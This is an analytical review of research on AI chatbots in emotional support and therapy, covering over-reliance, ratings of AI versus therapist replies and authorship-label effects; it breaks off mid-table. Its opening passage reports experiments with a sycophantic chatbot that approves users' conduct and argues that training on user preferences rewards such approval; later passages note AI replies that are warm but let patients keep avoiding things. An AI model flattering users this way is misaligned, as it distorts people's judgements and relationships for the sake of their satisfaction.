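In the live conversations, hidden instructions told the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so disapproval may have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

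It is also unclear whether approval made people's judgements worse in the live conversations. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong, although this was only a community's opinion. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they cannot show whether anyone later damaged a relationship or returned to the chatbot.

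Still, the ratings point to a problem with how companies train chatbots. If users prefer replies that approve of them, and companies train models on users' preferences, the models will learn to approve of users more often. A company that looks only at satisfaction and repeat visits would see this as an improvement.

### Does frictionless design cause over-reliance?

The strongest claims about frictionless design come from papers that tested no users. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that fluent, single-answer interfaces cause "severe automation bias" by satisfying people's desire for a definite answer. They used a computer to classify 1,223 research papers and found that 67.3% of those from early 2026 favoured frictionless design, which doesn't show how users behave. Liu and Almeda compare four existing products and describe making an image themselves,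 but leave the effects on users to future research.

Ibrahim and colleagues drew on other researchers' experiments and searched a public database of 1,339 AI incidents. They found that reported cases of over-reliance had increased as AI became more widespread. But wider use would produce more reports even if people were as careful as before, and the count doesn't show whether a product's interface contributed.

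The experiments support the narrower claim that people accept more advice when rejecting it takes more work. People also sometimes stop looking for an answer once they have one, which Marcoccia and colleagues found whether the advice appeared automatically or on request. But in the maze experiments, making errors easier to see reduced over-reliance, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone did not make advice more influential. None of these experiments tested constant availability or prompts to continue. Tests that deliberately add friction provide further evidence, but if adding a step helps, that does not prove that its absence caused the original problem.

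The harm also depends on which effort a designer removes. A link that opens the exact passage behind a claim makes the claim easier to check, while a button that inserts the claim into a report makes it easier to use unchecked. Both save effort, but this difference between them matters most for over-reliance.

Low-effort interfaces are also generally reasonable. People ask chatbots many questions where an error would do little harm, and checking every answer would waste more time than it saved. Xu and colleagues accept that reducing effort makes sense for looking up low-stakes information, but they object to using the same design for serious decisions.

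Low effort matters more to people who would otherwise get no help. Suppose 1,000 people have a question that a chatbot would answer correctly 90% of the time, and only half of them would find the right answer without it. If everyone uses the chatbot and accepts its answer, 900 get the right answer. Now suppose an extra step helps users catch half of the chatbot's errors but makes 20% of people stop using the chatbot. Of the 800 who continue, 760 get the right answer, as do 100 of the 200 who stop, so the total falls to 860. In this example, the step does more good than harm only if fewer than about 11% of people stop.

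The result would be different if those who gave up could ask a doctor or lawyer who was right 95% of the time. They would lose no accuracy by leaving, so the same step would be worthwhile however many left. Designers who test a safeguard on people with good alternatives may therefore underestimate how much it harms people without them. But people with nobody else to ask also have nobody to notice the chatbot's mistakes, and if those mistakes are dangerous, counting right answers understates the benefit of catching them.

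The argument from access justifies a chatbot that is cheap, easy to use and available at night, but it justifies one that always takes the user's side only if people would stop using a chatbot that disagreed with them. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful, which might put people off. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that approved of what they had done, but the alternative was one instructed to condemn it. People might be much more willing to return to a chatbot that listened sympathetically and then explained how the other person might see things.

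## How AI therapy replies are rated against those of human therapists

When people rate single written replies to someone with a problem, without knowing who wrote them, they usually rate chatbots' replies higher than professionals'. Ratings of whole therapy sessions are more mixed. In most of these studies, the raters were not the people receiving help, so their scores measure how good the help looks to an onlooker.

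### A contest between ChatGPT and therapists

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from ChatGPT 4.0 and 13 professional therapists to 18 vignettes about couples. (ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist.) In a sample vignette, one partner shows signs of depression and tells the other that hearing "snap out of it" makes them feel misunderstood.

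The human replies came from nine clinical psychologists, two marriage and family therapists, a counselling psychologist and a psychiatrist. Nine of the 13 had a background in couple therapy. Each of the 13 had a month to answer nine vignettes, with no length limit. Unlike the experts in earlier studies of this kind, they knew that their replies would compete with ChatGPT's.

The study used only one human reply to each vignette. The professionals had worked in two groups, and each group voted on the other's replies. ChatGPT also wrote several replies to each vignette, and eight members of the research team voted on those. The study therefore compared selected replies, not typical ones. Hatch and colleagues do not report how many replies ChatGPT wrote. If it wrote more than the six or seven available from the humans, its best reply had an advantage.

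ChatGPT's instructions also described much of what the raters would later score. They defined five "common factors" and told the model to do its best on each. Common factors are features, such as empathy and cultural competence, that successful therapies of different schools are thought to share. The professionals also knew that raters would compare the replies on common factors.

In March 2024, 830 Americans read either the human reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, for each vignette. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the reply understood the speaker, was caring, suited a therapy setting, was relevant to people of different backgrounds and was something a good therapist would say. The five ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35. Only 18% of the raters had ever been in couple therapy.

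Raters also guessed who had written each reply. They were right about 56.1% of the professionals' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, where random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely between vignettes. Raters recognised the human reply to one vignette 77.8% of the time, but to another only 33.2% of the time. Some replies evidently contained strong clues to their author and others contained misleading ones, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages.

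### The size of ChatGPT's lead

ChatGPT's replies scored 27.72 on average and the professionals' scored 26.12. The 1.6-point gap is about a third of a point on each seven-point question. Hatch and colleagues nonetheless report a standardised mean difference (*d*) of 1.63, which they call large.

A standardised mean difference (*d*) is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A gap of 1.6 points gives a *d* of 1.63 only if the spread is about one point, which is implausibly small on a scale that runs from 5 to 35. Hatch and colleagues do not state which spread they used. The figures they print beside the two averages, 0.83 and 0.82, would give a *d* of about 1.9, not 1.63.

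Their results also include a more realistic spread, from a statistical model that predicts ratings for each combination of vignette, author and guessed author. The predictions within a combination have a spread of about 3.1 points, and dividing by that gives a *d* of about 0.5. But 3.1 leaves out the considerable variation associated with raters' guesses. Including it widens the spread to about 4.1 points and lowers *d* to about 0.4.

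A randomly chosen score for a ChatGPT reply would be higher than a randomly chosen score for a human one about 88% of the time with a *d* of 1.63, and about 61% of the time with a *d* of 0.4. ChatGPT still leads at the lower figure, but many readers would prefer the human reply.

The lead is also less certain than its narrow interval (1.49 to 1.78) suggests. Thousands of ratings measure precisely how people scored these 36 replies, but they are much weaker evidence of how therapists and ChatGPT would compare on other vignettes or with other writers. When Hatch and colleagues had a computer program score the replies for empathy, so that each reply counted only once, ChatGPT led by 0.75, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.40.

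### What raters thought of replies they took for a machine's

Ratings differed much more by who raters thought had written a reply than by who had actually written it. Raters gave an average of 29.46 points to replies they attributed to a therapist and 23.78 to those they attributed to ChatGPT.

| Average score (share of that author's replies) | Rater guessed a therapist | Rater guessed ChatGPT |
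|---|---|---|
| A therapist wrote it | 28.80 (56.1%) | 22.74 (43.9%) |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 29.97 (48.8%) | 25.50 (51.2%) |

Hatch and colleagues call this a "stark attribution bias" and suggest that people may be averse to ChatGPT in the role of therapist. But raters' opinions of a reply could equally have shaped their guesses about who wrote it. They may have attributed replies they found cold or formulaic to a machine and replies that moved them to a person. The survey apparently asked for the score before the guess, which fits this second explanation, although people can form an impression of the author while they read. Because the table is based on raters' own guesses, distinguishing between the two explanations would require an experiment that assigns the author labels.

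No couple in distress received any of the replies, so the study cannot support the suggestion in Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs. ChatGPT, the latter wins* (2025) that such couples can find as much support from AI as from a therapist. In a later *Correction* to the study (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), the lead author disclosed owning a business that offers therapy. The business did not fund the study, and its income comes from seeing clients, so this interest gives the lead author no obvious reason to favour ChatGPT.

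### Compassion and empathy in other written replies

Other studies have found a similar lead without selecting the AI's best replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. The researchers generated five AI replies to each account and used them all.

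In the first two experiments, members of the public wrote the human replies. Ten people replied to all ten accounts, and the researchers kept the replies of the five most compassionate writers. In the third, the human replies came from five Toronto crisis line volunteers trained to support callers in distress. Raters gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the crisis volunteers 3.47. Raters who did not know the sources preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

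These volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voice, so writing a single message to a stranger is a different task for them. A compassion score also doesn't measure whether a responder would recognise that a caller was in danger.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues also compared the two human groups. Raters found the selected members of the public no less compassionate than the crisis volunteers and preferred neither group's replies. Perhaps the volunteers' training does little for the tone of a written message. But if raters cannot distinguish trained helpers from kind, untrained people who write well, high ratings are weak evidence of professional skill.

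In the fourth experiment, 58 people rated GPT-4's replies as more understanding, validating and caring than the crisis volunteers' replies. The largest difference was in caring (3.24 against 2.69). These perceptions explained only part of why GPT-4's replies were rated as more compassionate.

Health care provides a larger body of evidence. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies in which raters compared chatbots' and professionals' replies to real patients' questions. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the professionals for empathy. Pooling the 13 studies with usable figures gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference that large, a ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a professional's about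 73% of the time.

The pooled figure is an average of very different results. Individual studies ranged from a lead of 0.99 for dermatologists to one of 2.08 for ChatGPT over staff who answer patients' complaints. About 97% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. GPT-4's average lead was 1.03, while the older GPT-3.5's was 0.51 and could have been zero.

Most of the professionals were doctors, whose training and daily work differ from a therapist's. Only one of the pooled studies compared ChatGPT with licensed mental health professionals. It used questions from social media and found a lead of 0.97 for ChatGPT, close to the overall average.

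Howcroft and colleagues point out several other weaknesses. All the raters were onlookers, although some were patients with the same condition. In 14 of the 15 studies, the researchers measured empathy with an unvalidated method, usually a single question. The other study used an established ten-question scale and tested replies to just four common patient emails. It found that ChatGPT led neurologists by only 0.15, the smallest of its leads.

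Nearly all the exchanges were also one-off. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records in only two studies, and the results conflicted. ChatGPT was rated 0.48 higher in the general internal medicine study, while dermatologists were rated 0.99 higher in the other. Knowing a patient might help a clinician write a more personal reply, but two studies from different specialties are not enough to establish whether it does.

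Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based AI is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. The evidence does not establish this, because the studies measured whether onlookers found a reply empathic and did not measure what happened to the patients who received it.

### Length and wording

ChatGPT's replies in the couple therapy contest were 1.91 times as long as the professionals'. A longer reply has more room to acknowledge both partners' feelings, restate the problem and suggest something to do. Readers may also take length as a sign of care because a long message takes a person time to write, even though a chatbot can write one in seconds.

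Hatch and colleagues tested whether length and vocabulary explained the difference, but only in the computer program's scores, not in the 830 people's ratings. After they allowed for length and the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, ChatGPT's lead in empathy fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Its lead in "connection" fell from 1.00 to 0.83, and its lead in cultural competence rose from 0.81 to 0.97.

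With only 36 replies, these estimates are too imprecise to show how much length mattered. The adjusted interval for empathy, −0.73 to 1.18, includes both a clear human lead and a larger ChatGPT lead than before adjustment. ChatGPT also wrote most of the long replies and the professionals most of the short ones, so separating the effect of length from that of the author would require more short ChatGPT replies and more long human ones.

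ChatGPT's replies were also more positive in tone than the therapists' and, adjusted for length, contained about 30% more nouns and 40% more adjectives. Hatch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have described the couples' situations more fully and that raters liked this. Adjective counts cannot test that explanation, because they include decorative adjectives as well as apt ones.

One study in Howcroft and colleagues' review gives more direct evidence about length, because the same chatbot wrote both long and short replies. Medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies to questions about breast reconstruction as more empathic than replies from surgeons and other clinicians, but its brief replies did not score significantly higher than the clinicians'. The review cites a second study that also linked shorter replies to lower ratings.

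Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, gave people and AI the same target length, using messages from an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on thoughts and behaviour. The course treats people with persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Patients work through exercises, and a therapist answers their messages.

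Four psychologists who had worked on the course wrote replies to invented patient messages, spending a median of 18 minutes on each. The researchers ran an AI model, Llama 3.1, on their own computers and gave it the same summary of the treatment and the same target of 800 to 1,200 characters. The median reply exceeded that target for both the psychologists (1,587 characters) and the model (1,674). The researchers always used the model's first answer. Fifty-four psychologists and doctors then rated replies to five of the messages without knowing who had written them.

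| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Fit with the treatment | 4.13 | 4.13 |

The clinicians rated the AI clearly higher on empathy but saw no clear difference on the other ratings. This suggests that length does not fully explain why AI replies seem empathic, and that a chatbot can seem more empathic without seeming more helpful. But the experiment also differed from the couple therapy contest in its raters, AI model and kind of therapy, so the similar reply lengths may not be why the other ratings were closer.

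The clinicians were better than the public at telling whether a human or an AI had written a reply. They judged 79% of the psychologists' replies and 37% of the AI's to be human. Many took informal or uneven writing as a sign of a human author. Translation may have affected these clues, because the psychologists wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, while the AI wrote in English.

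Thirty of the clinicians also left comments, which were more critical of the AI than their ratings were. They described its replies as well written and structured, but generic and sometimes too empathetic. Some thought it challenged patients too little and might encourage them to keep avoiding things. They found the psychologists' replies less tidy but more personal, with more concrete suggestions for changing behaviour.

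Lamm and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. A single question about quality may be too crude to detect such faults, and people may be more likely to comment when they have a complaint. The mismatch matters because they propose having AI draft messages for therapists to check and send. A therapist who sees a polished, kind draft might approve it without noticing that it lets the patient avoid a difficult exercise. Lamm and colleagues warn of automation bias here.

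### Whole sessions

A reply to a vignette starts from facts that somebody else has chosen. In a session, the therapist has to find out what matters, decide what to work on and change course when something isn't helping. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) noted that research had shown AI outperforming human counsellors at single empathetic replies but had seldom examined how it behaves over a session.

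The most favourable result for AI comes from Limbic, a company that sells AI software. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested Limbic's software, which adds a layer of clinical reasoning to an ordinary language model. The study's 227 participants had live, unscripted sessions with a standalone model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), with the same kind of model plus Limbic's software, or with a licensed CBT therapist.

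Twenty-two clinicians, who did not know who had conducted each session, then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT. According to Limbic's summary, the models with its software outperformed both the standalone models and the human therapists on every skill assessed. Their average score was 43% higher than that of the standalone models. However, the participants' ratings of Limbic's software and the human therapists did not differ significantly.

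Several things could explain why the clinicians saw an advantage that the participants did not. The clinicians were looking for CBT techniques, such as setting an agenda and helping clients examine their own beliefs, and Limbic built its software to provide that kind of structure. Participants may not notice good technique, or may care more about feeling understood. Human therapists may also have offered something participants valued that does not appear in a transcript. Similar scores also do not prove that participants found the two equally good, which would require showing that any difference was smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

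Limbic has a financial interest in the result. Its researchers developed the product they tested, and City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* identifies Ross Harper, who co-wrote the study, as Limbic's chief executive and co-founder. Hiding the source of each transcript makes it harder for the clinicians to favour the product, but it does not prevent a company from choosing a comparison that suits its software or publicising the most flattering figures. Limbic reports in its summary, for example, that 74.3% of its AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions on one set of clinicians' ratings. A replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

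Mental health professionals and trainees rated a human therapist above ChatGPT-3.5 in a study first presented at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in May 2025 (Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues, *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5*, 2025). They rated one transcript from each on the same scale. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), ChatGPT-3.5 and a psychiatrist experienced in CBT each held a 45-minute text session with someone playing a patient, based on the same scenario. The raters did not know that AI was involved, though some commented that one therapist sounded like an AI program.

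Of the 75 people who completed the survey, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful and 16% rated ChatGPT that way. For setting an agenda, 52% gave the psychiatrist the top score and 28% gave it to ChatGPT. Raters also thought ChatGPT asked too few questions or failed to follow them up. A single reply to a vignette would not reveal this fault, because the writer never receives an answer to follow up.

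The American Psychiatric Association's press release *New Research* (2025) was headed "Human Therapists Surpass ChatGPT", but the study compared only one session with one human therapist and one session with ChatGPT. Using 75 raters makes it clearer how professionals judged those two transcripts, but not how therapists in general compare with chatbots. The release reports that 29% of raters found the human therapists highly effective, compared with under 10% for the AI. In the published abstract, those percentages refer only to how well the human therapist and ChatGPT each elicited feedback.

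The abstract is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, raters scored the two similarly for understanding the patient's inner reality, but the figures given are 36% and 19%, a statistically significant difference in favour of the psychiatrist. Fewer than half of the 208 people who received the survey completed it, so those who did may not have been typical.

A larger study of sessions found chatbots and human therapists close overall but with different strengths. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the research, led by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University, who also worked on the rating experiment with Lamm. Sixty-five students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second AI model tracked the time and the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should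 move to the next phase.

Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on a 66-point scale, where 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies that used the same scale.

The chatbot did better than the therapists at general skills such as empathy and collaboration with the client, but worse at techniques specific to CBT. It often failed to identify the beliefs behind a student's problem or to guide the student towards discovering something new, and it adapted its methods poorly to the individual. Lamm's clinicians had similarly complained that replies were warm but generic.

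Human therapists' small lead over the chatbot depends on which earlier studies one trusts. According to the abstract of *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the chatbot scored about the same as the therapists in the six best studies and clearly higher than those in five medium-quality studies. The human lead must therefore come from the remaining studies, which were apparently the weakest.

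These comparisons were indirect, though. The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and different raters had scored the human therapists, often from audio or video recordings in which they could hear tone of voice. The students also had milder problems than many patients in treatment, which may have made the chatbot's task easier. Herbener told Dolan that similar scores do not mean chatbots and therapists are equally effective.

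The studies of sessions may disagree partly because they tested different technology. Acevedo and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, while Limbic and Herbener's group both added software to steer the conversation. Limbic's software beat the standalone models it ran on, so a poor result for an ordinary chatbot does not show how well a purpose-built one would perform. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may well be better at CBT techniques, but raters would still be limited to what they can learn from a transcript.

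### What a reader can judge and what only a client can

Someone reading a single reply can judge whether it is clear, kind and responsive to what the person wrote, and whether its advice seems sensible. An expert can also spot an obvious error. These qualities matter, especially in text-based services, where one cold message might make a person give up. The replies that Lamm and colleagues tested closely resemble what a therapist on a text-based course writes every day.

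A test that rates only one reply encourages writers to put everything into it. A therapist who expects to see a couple again may ask one short question and wait for the answer. Readers who never see the answer cannot tell whether the question was good. They can more easily credit a long message that names every feeling, reassures both partners and offers three suggestions.

Suppose a patient writes that they skipped a friend's party because they were afraid of panicking. A chatbot might answer that this sounds exhausting and that it is fine to protect one's energy. Most readers would probably find that kind. A CBT therapist might agree that it sounds exhausting and then suggest visiting the friend for ten minutes, because avoiding feared situations tends to keep the fear going. The suggestion may seem less caring to a reader, and it may be wrong for this patient. The therapist finds out by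 asking afterward what happened, then adjusts the plan.

A reader of a whole transcript can see more, such as whether the therapist asked about the party, what the patient hoped to change, and whether the two agreed on a next step. Acevedo's raters noticed missing follow-up questions, and Herbener's noticed a lack of tailoring. But neither group could see whether the patient carried out the plan or came back the following week.

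Clients learn over weeks whether their therapist remembers what they said, whether a challenge that stung at first was fair, and whether they can say so when a session goes badly. Much of this is part of the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. Hatch and colleagues measured alliance by asking strangers whether a reply "understands the speaker". A stranger has no bond with the writer and no goals to agree on, so the answer can only indicate whether the reply looks like a promising start.

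Clients are also imperfect judges. They may not recognise poor technique, and they may prefer an adviser who takes their side, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy. A client can therefore be satisfied with a treatment that isn't reducing their symptoms, so trials measure symptoms separately.

Clients also usually know whether their therapist is a person, while most of the raters in these studies did not know whether a person had written the replies. Their scores therefore reflect only the words. Herbener told Dolan that one of the field's big open questions is whether a chatbot's warmth has the same clinical effect as a human's once clients know it comes from a chatbot.

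## What changes when people believe the advice comes from AI

People who turn to a chatbot for support usually know it is an AI, and this may change how they respond to its words. The label effect is the change in people's ratings of a text when they believe that an AI or a human wrote it.

Researchers can measure how believing that advice comes from AI affects readers by assigning authorship labels at random, which makes some of the labels false. Readers' own guesses, such as those in the couple therapy contest, cannot measure this effect because people may guess "therapist" when they like a reply. In a two-by-two design, an AI or a human writes the text, and researchers tell readers that an AI or a human wrote it, which gives four groups. Comparing the same texts under different labels isolates the effect of the label, and comparing different texts under the same label isolates the effect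 of the actual author. The design also shows whether the two effects interact, for instance whether an AI label lowers readers' opinion of an AI's text more than of a human's.

### Physicians' replies and ChatGPT's

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used this design with 1,454 people in the United States. Each participant read one patient's question from a Reddit forum, imagined being the patient, and rated a single reply written by either ChatGPT or a physician on the forum.

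| Average empathy rating, from 1 to 5 | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label, and the physician label added about 0.3 points to either author's replies. The two effects did not interact significantly, and the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's replies labeled as a physician's. With truthful labels, ChatGPT's replies still scored higher than the physicians', 3.30 to 2.58.

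Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern. The label changed trust by 0.36 points but the rated quality of the information by only about 0.2, probably because readers can partly judge information for themselves, while trust depends more on the source.

The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. In a separate comparison of the same replies, Ruben and colleagues put ChatGPT's lead at 0.65 points. They also excluded about two-fifths of their 2,484 recruits for failing checks, one of which was to name the author they had been given. Of the rest, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If people who doubted a label were more likely to fail the check, the results describe only those who accepted it.

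The physicians had also been answering strangers, anonymously and without pay. Trained coders who did not know who had written each reply found the physicians' replies far more hurried than ChatGPT's, with less reassurance and fewer signs of listening. ChatGPT's lead over these replies is weak evidence of how it would compare with a physician writing to a regular patient.

### How consistent the label effect is

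Earlier research suggested that labelling a message as AI-written could remove its advantage over a human's. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that believing a message came from AI made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that when the labels in that research were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

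The largest body of evidence comes from *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings of these replies were lower when they suspected, without any prompting, that the human had used AI. Because an AI wrote every reply, these studies cannot show how the label affects people's responses to human-written replies.

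People may rate advice credited to both a human and an AI no higher than advice credited to AI alone. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) compared ratings of the same medical advice under three labels. People rated it as less empathic and less reliable when the label said "AI" than when it said "human", with standardised mean differences of 0.27 and 0.28. The label "human + AI" lowered the ratings by nearly the same amount. A clinic that tells patients a doctor worked with AI on its messages may therefore get little credit for the doctor's part.

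The label effect is not always large enough to detect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments on relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4, using the texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher overall under every label. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, with 500 people, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 compared with 3.91 out of 5) and of emotional empathy, the sense that the writer shares the reader's feelings.

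Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text is limited. But in the first experiment, all eight averages, for two kinds of author on four ratings, were lower under the AI label than under the human label. A small effect that fell short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance would explain this better than no effect. Many people had also hardly noticed the label. The researchers excluded 288 of the first 931 participants for failing to recall the instructions, and in the second experiment they repeated the label on every page.

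Labels reversed students' preference between AI and human therapy transcripts in a study by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. The 84 clinical psychology students preferred the AI's transcripts when they did not know the source. When the researchers added labels, first false and then true, the students preferred whichever transcripts were labelled human. The same students rated the transcripts in all three phases, so they could easily have worked out what the study was about. As trainee therapists, they also had a reason to favour human therapists.

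An AI label can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people, in which participants sought support after minor slights such as a rude comment. Those who believed the support came from an AI worried less about being judged than those who believed it came from a coworker or a stranger, and they reported better well-being afterwards. Participants also expected little empathy from AI and thought more highly of its support when it exceeded their expectations. Raveendhran and Foulk measured these effects right after the support, and only for everyday upsets.

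Whether the label effect is a mistake depends on what people are rating. Identical medical advice is equally reliable whoever wrote it, although a reader who can't check the facts may reasonably use the source as a clue. With emotional support, the author is part of what the reader receives. "I feel for you" is false if a system without feelings wrote it, and a message from a person shows that someone took the time to write it. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as one would expect if people were responding to these differences.

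### Choosing human empathy while rating AI's higher

If people value human attention for its own sake, they may choose it even when they expect a less polished reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this in four experiments with truthful labels. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply from that source. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

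| Participants | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people online | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Five research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and selected members of the public | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 people online, own situations | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first row combine six questions, and those in the other rows are for empathy. ChatGPT wrote the AI replies in the first, second and fourth experiments, while the third reused replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected. ChatGPT's large lead in the first two experiments depended a good deal on which human writers it was compared with, since the lead shrank to 0.18 points against writers whom those researchers had picked for their skill.

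Wenger and colleagues call the combination of choices and ratings the "AI empathy choice paradox". One explanation they consider is that people value empathy because it takes effort from the other person. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, especially human ones. But they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so effort doesn't easily explain why they chose humans. They may have judged the AI's effort as if a person had written its replies. Another possible explanation is a general aversion to algorithms, unrelated to empathy.

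The preference for humans was also mild. In the experiment with people's own situations, 48% chose the human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split evenly. Some people may have been curious about both. The result may still make sense, just as it makes sense to prefer a friend's clumsy letter to a well-written card from a shop, though here the human was a stranger.

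The ratings are also limited because everyone received the kind of reply they had chosen, so the experiments could not show how the AI replies would seem to someone who had wanted a human.

### When people get the source they did not choose

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall an emotional event from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

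Between 63% and 76% of Shi, Fang and colleagues' participants chose the AI, unlike Wenger's participants. The researchers suggest that a live conversation makes people worry more about being judged than a single written reply does. Their participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also considerably more judgmental. Those who chose the AI expected a large difference in how judgmental the two would be, while those who chose the human expected almost none.

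Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied, but their ratings for empathy, enjoyment and wish to continue were not significantly higher. A language model scored the AI as equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference probably came from the participants. Ratings of human partners did not depend on which partner people had chosen.

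These human partners were untrained strangers typing under time pressure, which is a low standard for the AI to beat. The software moved people to the AI when no human partner turned up within three minutes, so the assignment was not perfectly random. More people in the human group also dropped out of the analysis because of technical problems or very short conversations.

The conversation also influenced which partner people would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

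A longer study with OpenAI found a smaller shift. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random, and the share choosing AI rose by nearly 12 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters but barely changed among those who discussed impersonal ones. The topic therefore mattered more than getting used to the chatbot. However, the results leave out most of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers also recorded only what participants said they would do, so the study can't show whether anyone confided less in friends.

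### The Stockholm trial

None of these experiments measured whether anyone's mental health improved. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) applied the two-by-two design to an actual treatment in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. The 263 participants were adults with social anxiety, an intense fear of social situations, who either took a nine-week online CBT course or waited for it. The course was based on a Swedish self-help book and included exercises in which people faced situations they feared. Most participants received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

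Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback. Ten were psychology students in their final term of clinical training and three were licensed psychologists. OpenAI models, mainly GPT-5.1, drafted the AI feedback using only the homework, and a licensed psychologist read each draft before participants received it. Participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment.

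At the end, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Actual source of feedback | Stated source | Participants | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
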